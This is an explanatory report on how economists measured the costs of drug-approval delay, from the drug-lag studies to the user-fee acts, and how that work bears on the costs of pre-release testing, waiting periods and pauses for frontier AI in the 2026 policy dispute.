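# Estimating what safety rules cost by delaying AI, using the economics of regulatory delay

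## What is the safety tax, and what does drug approval have to do with it?

The safety tax is everything that people give up because of a safety rule or safeguard. In artificial intelligence, it consists of weaker performance, extra computing, later release, and products that nobody builds. Economists have studied a similar trade-off in medicine since the early 1970s. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged the evidence about it. Scholars call this approval regulation. It keeps some harmful drugs away from patients but makes them wait for useful ones. In the economics of regulatory delay, researchers try to estimate how much patients lose by waiting. Both sides of the argument over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now draw on that work.

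### The dispute of 2026

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order on the release of advanced AI models. He said models that could create security vulnerabilities should be released only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". In *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, Goldman (2026) traced the idea to alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit flaws in software.

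Critics replied that drug approval itself causes deaths by delaying treatment. In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, policy analysts Chilson and Thierer (2026) gave the example of propranolol, a beta-blocker. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. They argue that patients died in the meantime and that nobody blamed the agency because such deaths go unseen, in what they call an "invisible graveyard". Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, made the same argument about drug approval in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), responding to press reports that Trump was considering a government veto over new AI models.

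The administration dropped Hassett's idea within the month. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly tamped down his comments inside the administration, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). On 21 May Trump postponed signing a draft order that was already voluntary, saying that it "could have been a blocker". The order he signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The leaked draft had allowed 90 days, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The signed order also includes a clause that bars reading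 the scheme as authority for mandatory licensing.

A person can support safety rules for AI and still worry about regulatory delay. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory tests of frontier models and a government power to block their release. He also worried that drug regulators would be too slow for the medicines that AI will help to discover. Few people in this dispute deny that delay has a cost, but they disagree about how large that cost is and what benefits the delay brings.

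### Thalidomide, the 1962 amendments and the drug lag

American drug law grew out of two disasters. In 1937 a badly prepared antibiotic, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law then required manufacturers to test medicines for safety. Congress responded in 1938 with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to submit an application to the FDA proving that a drug was safe before marketing it.

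The other disaster happened mostly in Europe. Javorsky retells it in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* to argue for testing AI before release. A German company began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sleeping pill and a treatment for morning sickness. It was already on sale in dozens of countries when the American application reached Frances Kelsey in 1960, during her first month as an FDA reviewer. Kelsey knew of neurological side effects in long-term users, found the company's evidence of safety inadequate, and refused approval. The American licensee visited her dozens of times to try to change her mind. By 1961 doctors in Europe were reporting severe birth defects in the children of women who had taken the drug. It probably harmed at least 10,000 children.

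Congress then passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which required manufacturers to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug works, as well as that it is safe. The AI Now Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, dates the FDA's responsibility for efficacy to this law. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide with the safety powers of 1938, yet Congress responded to her success by requiring a different kind of evidence. The new requirement adds to the cost of regulation because showing that a drug works usually takes larger and longer trials than an initial check for harm. The economist Tomas Philipson told Fox News that effectiveness trials, not safety, take up most of the time in drug approval. Hassett's phrase "proven safe" therefore describes the 1938 law better than the law today.

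The phrase "drug lag" came into use in the early 1970s, when clinical pharmacologists, notably William Wardell, compared when new medicines reached patients in Britain and the United States and found that many had reached Americans later. Drug lag now means the extra time before a drug reaches patients because of approval rules. Much of the difficulty is in showing that the rules caused the delay. Propranolol's three-year gap between Europe and America shows that something held the drug back in America, but a company may also apply late for commercial reasons. Economists added the term "drug loss" for drugs that companies never develop because approval rules make them unprofitable.

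### The four parts of the safety tax

AI researchers separately developed a similar idea, which they usually call an alignment tax. It is the extra cost of building a system that reliably does what people intend, compared with building one that does not. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and its spread to Paul Christiano, both early writers on AI safety. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, treats "safety tax" as a synonym. It warns that the word "tax" can mislead, since the cost includes developers' time, computing and lost performance as well as money. The entry describes a range from no tax, where a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one and nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one, to a maximum tax, where making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness.

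For the economics of delay the term has to be wider, so that it takes in the effects of laws as well as of a developer's own precautions. Each of its four parts has an example in AI:

- Weaker performance: Anthropic's Claude Fable came back from a government-forced shutdown in 2026 with guardrails that switch users to weaker models more often, according to Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*.
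- Extra computing: a safer model that must write two answers and keep the better one, in order to match a less safe rival, needs twice the computing for each request.
- Later release: OpenAI delayed the rollout of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request, as Londoño also recounts.
- Products never built: the makers of ChatGPT Health and Amazon's health assistant confine them to healthy living and chronic disease, which keeps them within an FDA exception for "general wellness", according to the advocacy group Free the People's *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*; the missing product is a version that diagnoses.

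An analyst can sometimes convert one part of the tax into another. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Jan Leike wrote when he worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to restore it. If a safer model needs T per cent more computing to recover its old score on a task, the tax on that task is T per cent. If it needs two attempts at every task, the tax is 100 per cent. If one task in ten needs four attempts, Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent, which counts all four attempts as additional. The tax is 30 per cent if the model would have made one attempt anyway, so even this simple example depends on what the analyst assumes would have happened otherwise.

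The tax can also be negative, when alignment work makes a product better. OpenAI's training of InstructGPT to follow instructions began as alignment work, and Leike reported that most of the company's customers preferred InstructGPT to models of similar size without that training.

Products never built are much harder to document than the other three parts. Researchers can look up the date of a late launch or the test score of a weaker model. But if no company has released a diagnostic chatbot, the reason might be FDA rules, fear of lawsuits, or that the chatbot would not yet work well enough.

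### How to count the cost of a delay

The cost of delay is measured against a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and a testing rule holds it until June. If the developer would have spent two of those three months on its own tests anyway, the rule delays the release by only one month. The same reasoning applies to Trump's order of June 2026. Most major developers had already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, examine their models before public release, and CSIS doubted that the order would change what they do. Compared with what developers would have done anyway, a 30-day window might add little or no delay.

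The next step is to value what users and sellers miss during the delay. (The sums from here on are illustrative.) A user who would pay up to $50 a month for an AI model, and pays $20, has a consumer surplus of $30, which is the most the user would have paid minus the price. If serving that user costs the seller $8, the seller has a producer surplus of $12, which is revenue minus the variable cost of supply. The two surpluses total $42. If the user's activity also does $5 of harm to other people, say through spam, the social surplus is $37, and a month's delay forgoes that amount, though the seller's accounts would have shown only the $20.

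Health benefits must also be converted into money. Analysts do this using the value of a life-year, which is the sum they treat as equal to one more year of life. If a diagnostic tool would give 50 patients two extra years each, and the analyst values a life-year at $100,000, the tool's benefit is $10 million. If the analyst chooses $200,000 instead, the estimate doubles to $20 million, even though the patients gain the same number of years.

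Analysts also discount later benefits, counting them for less than present ones, at a yearly rate called the discount rate. A $100 benefit ten years from now counts as about $74 today at a discount rate of 3 per cent, and about $51 at 7 per cent.

Discounting helps to distinguish benefits that a rule postpones from benefits that it destroys. For example, a translation model might yield a social surplus of $100 million a year for five years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, and counting each year's benefit at the start of that year, the total is worth about $472 million. If a rule delays the launch by a year and the five years of benefits simply start later, the loss is only the discount, about $14 million. If a better model will replace this one on a fixed date regardless of the delay, the rule removes one year of use and costs $100 million. If the delay makes the project unprofitable and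 the developer abandons it, the entire $472 million is lost, more than thirty times the loss from postponement alone.

AI models are often replaced within 10 to 15 months, as Chilson and Thierer point out, so a three-month wait could take a quarter of a model's useful life. But if the rule also delays the successor by three months, the older model keeps its full year of use, and the delay carries over to every later model. In medicine, a temporary delay can still be a permanent loss for an individual, because a patient who dies during a one-year wait gains nothing when the drug launches.

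A rule also prevents harm, which has to be weighed against these losses. A regulator can make two kinds of mistake. False approval lets through a product that does more harm than good, and false rejection blocks or delays a product that does more good than harm. Suppose 100 products are under review. Ninety are worth $10 million each, and the other ten do $50 million of damage each. Letting everything through gives a net benefit of $400 million. A strict test that stops all ten harmful products, but also wrongly stops 20 good ones, gives $700 million. If each harmful product does only $15 million of damage, letting everything through gives $750 million, while the test still gives $700 million. The test stops 20 good products in both cases, so that number alone can't show whether the test is worthwhile.

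Delay can also be valuable in itself when a decision is hard to undo. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the files that let anyone run a copy. Publication would be worth $10 million if the model is safe and would cost $30 million if it is not, and the two are equally likely. Publishing at once has an expected value of minus $10 million, and never publishing is worth nothing. If a test can first reveal whether the model is safe, the developer can publish only if it is, so waiting is worth $5 million minus the costs of the test and the delay. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from postponing a hard-to-reverse choice until more is known.

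For dangers that persist over time, the hazard is the chance per unit of time that a harm happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard stays at 1 per cent a month, the chance of getting through a year without the harm is about 89 per cent.

### The AI rules whose cost is at issue

Testing before release is the AI safety rule most like drug approval. Amodei would require it for models above a computing-power threshold, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Testing takes money and time even when a model passes, and a model that fails may never reach the public.

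A waiting period is a set time that must pass before a developer releases a model or puts it to some further use. It can run alongside tests, and then it adds delay only if the tests finish before the period ends. The 30 days in Trump's order work somewhat like a voluntary waiting period, since the government uses the time to examine the model.

A pause stops a whole class of work, regardless of the merits of any particular model. The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, organised an open letter asking developers to stop work on larger frontier systems for six months. Pauses are one form of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance.

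Another form is a limit on research computing, which caps the computing power a developer may use for the experiments behind its next models. Such a limit doesn't hold back a finished product, so there is no late launch to observe. An analyst has to estimate how much faster research would have gone without the cap, and then what the lost progress would have been worth.

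## How did economists measure the delay that approval rules caused?

To estimate the cost of delay in drug approval, economists first had to measure how long the delay was and how many drugs it kept from patients. They couldn't observe American medicine without the amendments Congress passed in 1962, so they needed something to compare it with. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain. The economist Sam Peltzman compared what happened after 1962 with a forecast based on earlier years. Later researchers compared the FDA before and after a 1992 law that set deadlines for its reviews.

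### Drugs that reached Britain first

*Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the drugs that came on sale in the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Britain had similar standards of medical practice, but until 1971 its regulators did not require formal proof that a new drug worked. The comparison implicitly assumes that under British rules, Americans would have received new drugs when British patients did.

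Wardell and Lasagna give the full counts in their 1975 book, *Regulation and Drug Development*. Across nine areas of medicine they found 180 new drugs, of which 82 had reached both Britain and the United States by the end of 1971. Britain got 43 of these first, by an average of 2.8 years, and the United States got 25 first, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 arrived in the same year. Wardell and Lasagna added up the leads in "drug-years", where one drug available one year earlier counts as one. Britain had 120 drug-years of earlier access and the United States had 59. Britain's net lead averaged about nine months across all 82 drugs, far less than its 2.8-year average lead on the drugs it got first.

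The larger difference was in the 98 drugs sold in only one of the countries, of which Britain had 77 and the United States had 21. Some of the 77 reached the United States later. Cromolyn sodium, an asthma drug sold in Britain from 1968, reached Americans in 1973, so a count made in 1971 records it as missing and a count made in 1973 records it as a five-year lag. Neither count includes drugs that no company developed. A comparison between countries can therefore measure drug lag fairly well, but it misses much of the drug loss.

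The gap was widest for heart, lung and stomach drugs and for diuretics, while each country had a similar number of cancer drugs that the other lacked. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that the lag persisted, averaging 1.9 years in both halves of that decade. But the gap in exclusive drugs had narrowed, with 70 available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States.

These studies used the dates when drugs went on sale, so they also count any delay caused by companies applying late. Two pieces of evidence suggest that late applications don't explain all of the delay. Wardell's 1979 essay *Rx* listed drugs from American companies that had gone on sale in many other countries before the United States, which was the fifteenth market for one of them, the anti-inflammatory indomethacin. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*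 (1978), reported that most American discoveries went on sale at home first before 1962, but that a growing share reached Britain first after that. If companies had merely preferred foreign markets, they would have had little reason to change their habits just then.

Changes in the early 1970s provided another test. British drug review became more formal after a new law took effect in 1971, while American officials were trying to modernise theirs. If strict rules caused the American lag, the gap between the two countries should have narrowed. Wardell and Lasagna found that by 1974 it had narrowed in several areas, and Britain's lead in antibacterial drugs had disappeared. However, three years is a short period, and the gap could also have narrowed because Britain slowed down.

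### The beta-blocker delay

Beta-blockers, which reduce the strain on the heart, became the best-known case of drug lag. When propranolol reached Americans in 1968, three years after it reached British patients, the FDA approved it only for relatively minor uses, chiefly certain disorders of heart rhythm. Approval for angina, the chest pain that comes from poor blood supply to the heart, followed in 1973. In 1975 the FDA had still not approved the drug for high blood pressure. (Chilson and Thierer's date of 1978 for both uses is therefore too late for angina.)

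The length of the delay depends on which of these dates an analyst uses. Launch dates give a delay of three years, but leave out the five more years before the angina approval. The approval dates overstate how long some patients waited, because American doctors could legally prescribe propranolol for angina once it was on sale for any use, and at least one major American textbook recommended it. Doctors who did so faced a greater legal risk if a patient sued them, and the manufacturer could not give instructions for the unapproved use.

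Americans also lacked every other beta-blocker on sale in Britain. Large American trials of these drugs stopped for a time because of a suspicion that they caused tumours in one strain of mouse. Wardell surveyed specialists at British teaching hospitals to find out whether the gap mattered. They predicted that if beta-blockers disappeared, two-thirds of the angina patients taking them would have worse control of symptoms, and a fifth would have a worse outlook. These were opinions about patients whom older drugs had mostly failed to help, and many specialists pointed out that nobody yet knew how any angina drug affected survival.

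A count of drug-years gives a year of access to practolol, another beta-blocker, the same weight as a year of access to propranolol, regardless of each drug's benefits and harms. In 1979 Wardell estimated that practolol could save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally after heart attacks. By then British doctors had learned that it could cause severe injuries. Wright (1975), in *Untoward effects associated with practolol administration*, described eye damage in 27 patients, three of whom lost much of their sight. The following year a minister told Parliament of 14 deaths among patients who had received the drug, according to Hansard (1976). Wardell knew about the injuries and thought the benefit to heart patients far outweighed them.

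### Peltzman's missing drugs

Peltzman tried to count the drugs that never reached the market. His 1973 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy* covered new chemical entities, which are drugs built on a molecule that no company has sold before. About 42 reached the U.S. market each year from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman forecast how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments, rather than assuming that the old average would have continued. He supposed that companies bring out more drugs some time after demand for medicine rises. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he related the number of new drugs to earlier demand, measured by such things as prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors' services. He then put the later values of those measures into the same equation, which gave a forecast of 41 new drugs a year. The actual number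 was 25 a year lower, or about 60 per cent, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the new law. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) recounts that he also found that new American drugs had fallen by 54 per cent relative to British ones.

Congress had meant to keep some drugs off the market, so the missing 25 were a loss only if they would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that if the law had mainly kept out ineffective drugs, their share of new drugs should have dropped after 1962. He used ratings from hospitals, expert panels that advised state welfare agencies, and the American Medical Association's Council on Drugs. These suggested that fewer than one in ten new drugs was ineffective, both before and after the law. The association's ratings showed more ineffective drugs before 1963, but ineffective drugs made up a slightly larger share of sales afterwards.

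He also looked at how sales changed as a drug aged. Doctors and patients who discover that a drug doesn't work should stop buying it, so if the law was screening out bad drugs, the new drugs of the late 1960s should have held their sales better than those of the 1950s, but they didn't. The test is reliable only if doctors can tell from experience which drugs work. They often can't, which is one reason for running controlled trials, and an ineffective drug with a good reputation might keep its sales for years.

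Peltzman concluded that the amendments had, on balance, cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their prescriptions. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) put the net loss he estimated at $300 million to $400 million a year.

### Other reasons for the fall

Peltzman's forecast included demand for drugs but not the difficulty of discovering them, so anything that made discovery harder after 1962 would appear in his results as an effect of the law. Grabowski and colleagues set out three possibilities.

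One explanation for the fall in US drug approvals was that the easy discoveries had run out. Alexander Schmidt, who headed the FDA in the mid-1970s, argued that the 1950s had produced so many good drugs that improving on them had become hard. He pointed out that approvals were also falling in England, France and Germany. Wardell called this argument specious because knowledge of pharmacology was growing quickly.

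Another possible cause was the thalidomide disaster. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that after it, patients would be warier of new drugs, doctors would be slower to prescribe them, and companies would take fewer risks with their reputations. He said new drugs would have become scarcer even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". The third possibility was that toxicology had advanced, and companies would have adopted its more expensive tests without any law, to protect themselves from lawsuits.

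All three changes happened at about the same time as the amendments, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the amendments using American data alone. The economist Martin Baily had tried in 1972. To measure how depleted the opportunities for new drugs were, he averaged the number of drugs launched over an earlier seven-year period, on the theory that the more drugs had already been discovered, the fewer were left to find. In data up to 1969, both this measure and the new law appeared to matter, and the law alone seemed to have multiplied the research cost of a new drug by 3.8. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the effect of past discoveries was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, so Baily's measure could not reliably show whether opportunities were running out.

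### Britain as a control

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of the American amendments from other causes. Scientific knowledge crosses borders, so a shortage of good ideas should have hurt both countries. Thalidomide had directly harmed British families, so it should have made British doctors and companies at least as cautious as American ones. British companies could also use the new safety tests. But Britain did not adopt most of the amendments' requirements until 1971. The researchers therefore assumed that, without the amendments, American research productivity would have fallen at the same rate as in Britain.

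They measured productivity as the number of new drugs that a country's laboratories discovered and brought to market at home for every million inflation-adjusted dollars the industry had spent on research about five years earlier.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British fall reflects every cause except the American law, the law accounts for the remaining factor of two, which means it doubled the research cost of each new drug.

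They then checked this with a regression on American data from 1954 to 1974:

log(N/E) = −0.49 − 0.85D − 0.10T₁ − 0.15T₂

N is the number of new drugs and E is the earlier research spending, so N/E is productivity. D is 0 up to 1961 and 1 afterwards. T₁ counts the years up to 1960 and T₂ the years after it. The researchers took the 0.15 from Britain, where productivity fell by about 15 per cent a year in the 1960s, rather than estimating it from American data. They therefore subtracted a decline as large as Britain's before estimating the law's effect. The coefficient on D, −0.85, means that American productivity dropped by a further factor of about 2.3 (e raised to the power 0.85). In another version, they replaced D with the FDA's average approval time, which had risen from 7 months before 1962 to 27 months from 1967, and the factor was about 1.9. Across all versions, the factor ranged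 from 1.8 to 2.3.

Grabowski and colleagues regarded this estimate as a minimum. Britain had tightened its own safety checks in 1963, and British companies hoping to sell in America had to meet American requirements. Both would have made British research less productive, but the method attributes that decline to causes other than regulation. The estimate could also be too high or too low because they had only two years of British productivity figures from before the amendments. If 1960 and 1961 were unusual years for either country, the sixfold and threefold falls would both be unreliable.

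The last row of the table gives some support to their explanation. American productivity fell from 57 per cent of Britain's in 1960–61 to 23 per cent in 1962–66, then rose to 48 per cent in 1970–74, after Britain began to require proof of efficacy. American companies were also moving research to Britain in those years, which makes the later figures harder to interpret.

The British figures suggest that Schmidt was partly right, since a threefold fall in a country without the American law needs another explanation. They also suggest that Peltzman's estimate of 25 drugs lost a year was too high. If companies would have spent the same amount on research without the amendments, and the law multiplied the cost of each drug by 1.8 to 2.3, there would have been roughly 29 to 37 new drugs a year without it instead of 16. That is a loss of 13 to 21 drugs a year. The loss would be larger if the higher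 cost also led companies to spend less on research, but Grabowski and colleagues could not estimate that effect with any precision.

### Faster review after 1992

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which allowed the FDA to charge companies for reviewing their applications, starting at $100,000 for one that included clinical data. In return, the agency agreed to act on 90 per cent of priority applications within six months and 90 per cent of standard ones within twelve. It could meet a deadline by sending the company a list of deficiencies instead of an approval. Congress renewed the scheme in 1997 and 2002.

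Companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective, so the change let researchers study review time separately from the standard of evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) used data on 662 new drugs approved between 1979 and 2002. The average time from application to approval fell from 33.6 months in 1979–86 to 28.2 in 1987–92, 18.6 under the first act and 16.1 under the second.

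Approval was evidently getting faster before anyone paid a fee, so a simple comparison of before and after would overstate the effect of the acts. The researchers estimated the earlier trend and then measured how far approval times departed from it once the acts were in force. They adjusted for the type of drug, its priority status, whether it treated a rare disease, whether the company was foreign, and how long clinical development had taken. Approval times fell by about 1.7 per cent a year before the acts, 9 or 10 per cent a year under the first act, and about 5 per cent a year under the second. To get the counterfactual for each drug, the researchers removed the effect of the acts from the equation and predicted how long approval would have taken on the old trend.

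In a companion paper, *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues reported that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. They calculated that approval times would have fallen to 20.4 months on the old trend, so roughly four of the ten months saved would have come anyway and six were due to the acts.

This answers the objection that reviews were already speeding up, provided that the old trend would have continued at the same pace. Peltzman's forecast has a similar weakness, because in both cases the estimated effect of the law includes the effects of anything else that changed after it passed. Campaigners for AIDS and cancer patients, for example, were pressing the FDA to move faster at the time. The adjustments for drug type and priority status account for some of that pressure, but the researchers, unlike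 Grabowski and colleagues, had no other country to use as a control.

Fees do not always speed up approval. Mulligan reports that after Congress introduced them for generic drugs in 2012, the median approval time rose from 32 to 42 months by 2015. Mulligan suggests that the 1992 act worked because companies, patients and the FDA all gained from it, whereas faster approval of generics takes sales away from companies whose patents have expired.

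The six months also come from only one stage of a drug's development, the review. Wardell reported that in 1976 a drug took nearly nine years to go from the application for human trials to approval, with about six years spent on the trials and two and a half on review. Even instant review would have left the trials in place, and companies would have run some of them without any law. The user-fee studies therefore measure only part of drug lag. They don't measure drug loss, because the 662 drugs had all won approval and data on them can't show how many others companies abandoned.

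A 2012 study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared approvals from 2001 to 2010. It found that the FDA reviewed new drugs faster than its European and Canadian counterparts, and that most drugs that both American and European regulators approved reached the American market first. Wardell's method would now find little or no American lag, even if approval rules still delay drugs. European regulators also require proof of efficacy, and comparing two strict systems can't reveal a delay that both cause.

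## How is a delay converted into dollars and years of life?

Under the user-fee acts of 1992 and 1997, new drugs reached American patients several months sooner than they would have on the old trend. In a study circulated in 2005 and published in 2008, Philipson and colleagues also estimated that those months were worth tens of billions of dollars. More recent estimates of the cost of drug delay reach trillions, and most of the difference comes from a few assumptions.

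### Delay as postponement

A drug is worth nothing to patients or to its maker until the regulator approves it. While it is on sale it yields a social surplus each year, which Philipson and colleagues count as consumer surplus plus producer surplus. They define the drug's total worth, W, as the sum of these yearly surpluses, with a discount for later years:

W = βᵃ ∫₀ᵐ βᵗ (sₜ + πₜ) dt

Regulators approve the drug a years after some starting date, such as the day the company applied, and it stays on sale for m years. In year t after launch, consumers gain sₜ and producers gain πₜ. The discount factor β is 1/(1 + r), where r is the discount rate, so a rate of 3 per cent gives a β of about 0.97. The integral adds up the surpluses, discounted to launch day, and βᵃ discounts that total back to the starting date.

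A delay increases the approval time, a, and changes nothing else. If approval takes d years longer, the drug's worth falls from W to W × βᵈ, a loss of W × (1 − βᵈ).

Suppose a drug yields $100 million a year for 15 years, counting each year's surplus at its start, and approval takes two years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, W is about $1,159 million. If the review takes another six months, W falls by 1.5 per cent, or $17 million. This loss is smaller than the $50 million the drug yields in six months because the drug also stays on sale six months later than it otherwise would. At 9 per cent, W is $740 million, but the same delay costs $31 million because the extra sales at the end make up for less of the early loss.

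If a drug does more harm than good, its yearly surpluses are negative, and a longer review is a benefit.

The formula treats every delay as a postponement of benefits, even when patients die waiting for the drug. It offsets their loss with the gain to later patients, who get the drug for six more months at the end of its period of use, so the estimated harm can be small even when the delay causes deaths.

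Patents also complicate the estimate because they usually expire on a fixed date, so an earlier launch gives the company more time without competitors. Philipson and colleagues left this effect out of their calculations. They judged it small because the extra protected months come about 12 years after launch, when discounting has shrunk their value, and because American law capped a drug's protected time on the market at 14 years.

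### What the user-fee acts were worth

The researchers had sales figures from 1998 to 2002 for 284 drugs launched under the acts. They filled in the other years from the typical life cycle of 816 drugs, whose sales peaked about 13 years after launch. They then valued each drug's sales twice, starting once from its actual approval date and once from the later date that their regression predicted without the acts. The earlier dates raised the present value of 15 years of sales by about $14 billion at a 3 per cent discount rate. (All their figures are in 1992 dollars.)

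To get from sales to producer surplus, they subtracted 20 per cent for the variable cost of making and supplying the drugs. They based this on the prices of generic copies, which suggested that most brand-name drugs sold for more than four times what they cost to make. They then subtracted $0.9 billion in user fees, which left producers with a gain of about $11 billion.

Consumer surplus is harder to estimate, because sales figures show what buyers paid but not the most they would have paid. The researchers tried two assumptions. In one, demand follows a straight line. Suppose a treatment costs $20 to make, one patient would pay up to $180 for it, and each further patient would pay a dollar less than the one before. A company with a patent earns the most by charging $100, at which price it sells to 80 patients and makes a profit of $6,400. Those patients would have paid $140 on average, so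 their surplus is $40 each, or $3,200 in total, which is half the profit. When the patent expires and competitors push the price down to $20, 160 patients buy the treatment and their surplus is $12,800, twice the old profit. These ratios of one half and two hold for any straight-line demand curve if each unit costs the same to make.

In the other case, the company charges every patient the most that patient would pay. Consumers then gain nothing until the patent expires.

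| Gain from faster approval, in billions of 1992 dollars | 3% discount rate | 9% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Producer surplus | 11 | 13 |
| Consumer surplus if demand is a straight line | 19 | 17 |
| Consumer surplus if each patient pays the maximum under patent | 7 | 5 |
| Social surplus if demand is a straight line | 31 | 30 |
| Social surplus if each patient pays the maximum under patent | 18 | 18 |

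Some of the totals are off by a billion dollars because of rounding. The gain in social surplus is between $62 million and $109 million per drug. The total gain is about 1.2 per cent of the 284 drugs' total value, which at a 3 per cent discount rate corresponds to an average speed-up of about five months. That is close to the six months that Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attributed to the acts by 2002.

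Tripling the discount rate barely changes the totals. In the straight-line case, the higher rate cuts the total value of the drugs from about $2.5 trillion to $0.8 trillion, but it raises the share that depends on faster approval from 1.2 to 3.7 per cent, so the two effects nearly cancel. They would not cancel for a product that sold for only a year or two, because tripling the rate would nearly triple the cost of postponing it.

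Some omissions make the estimate too low. It covers only American sales, though sales abroad were typically 75 to 100 per cent as large, and faster American approval may have brought drugs to other countries sooner. It also leaves out any change in drug loss.

Other omissions make the estimate too high. The calculation counts each new drug's whole surplus and subtracts nothing for the older drug that patients would have taken in the meantime. If a new blood-pressure pill is only slightly better than the old one, patients lose only that slight improvement during a six-month delay. Philipson and colleagues acknowledged that a fuller analysis would allow for this. Sales are also an uncertain measure of what patients gain, because insured patients can use drugs they would never buy at full price.

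### From dollars to life-years

Philipson and colleagues also reported that faster approval had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They calculated this by dividing the dollar gains by the value of a life-year, which they put at $100,000 to $300,000. They did not follow patients and count the years gained.

The published estimate of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years comes from dividing $18 billion and $31 billion by $100,000 per life-year, the lowest value in that range. Dividing by $300,000 instead gives 60,000 to about 103,000. The paper's assumptions therefore support anything from 60,000 to 310,000 life-years, and the low end is only just above 56,000, the paper's extreme upper bound on the life-years lost to drugs later withdrawn.

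The life-years are the same estimate in different units, and they add no evidence that patients became healthier.

One entry in the researchers' table of life-years appears to be a mistake. As a cautious alternative, they used sales alone as a lower bound on social surplus, and the table converts $7 billion in sales to 70,000 life-years. But $7 billion covers only the years after patents expire. In the text, they add $14 billion for the years under patent, for a total of $21 billion, or 210,000 life-years.

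Other researchers start with the loss to individual patients. A study from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, estimated that getting combination therapy one year earlier was worth $16,000 to someone with HIV, and getting it three years earlier was worth $46,000, almost three times as much. This approach counts each year without treatment as a nearly complete loss to the patient, because treating someone else later doesn't make up for it. For a fatal disease, that is more realistic than counting the benefits as only postponed, but the analyst has to know how well the drug works and how many patients would have taken it.

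### From billions to trillions

Two decades later, Philipson (2026) gave a far larger figure in *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation*, writing that developing medical products one to six years faster would be worth between $10 trillion and $49 trillion. According to Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*, the estimate comes from *The Multi-Trillion Dollar Opportunity in Reforming the FDA*, a report published by the free-market group Unleash Prosperity.

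| | Philipson and colleagues, 2005 | Philipson, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 284 drugs | Drugs, biologics and medical devices |
| Time saved | About five months on average | One to six years |
| Consumer gain per dollar of sales | $0 to $0.40 under patent | About $15 |
| Total gain | $18–31 billion | $10–49 trillion |

Much of the jump comes from the assumed gain to consumers. In the straight-line case of 2005, a company keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales after variable costs, and patients get half as much again, or 40 cents. Philipson now puts the gain at about 15 times the price, citing "a substantial base of economic evidence". He explains the multiple with a toothbrush. Someone who would pay $100 to be able to brush their teeth for a year, and pays $5 for the brush, has a multiple of 20. (Strictly, $100 is everything the person would pay, and the consumer surplus is $95, or 19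 times the price. At a multiple of 15 the distinction changes the result by less than a tenth.)

Philipson puts net American sales of medical products in 2024 at $676 billion. Multiplying that by 15 gives $10.1 trillion, which matches the estimate for one year. Using the straight-line ratios instead of 15, and counting both patients and companies, would give about $0.8 trillion for the same year.

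The two multiples imply different markets. With straight-line demand, a company with a patent captures two-thirds of the social surplus. If patients gain 15 times what they pay, the company captures about a twentieth. That could be true of a cheap pill that prevents heart attacks, or of a drug whose price an insurer has bargained down. An analyst can reach a high multiple by valuing the health a drug produces rather than what patients would pay for it, but then the result depends on the value of a life-year and on how well the drug works.

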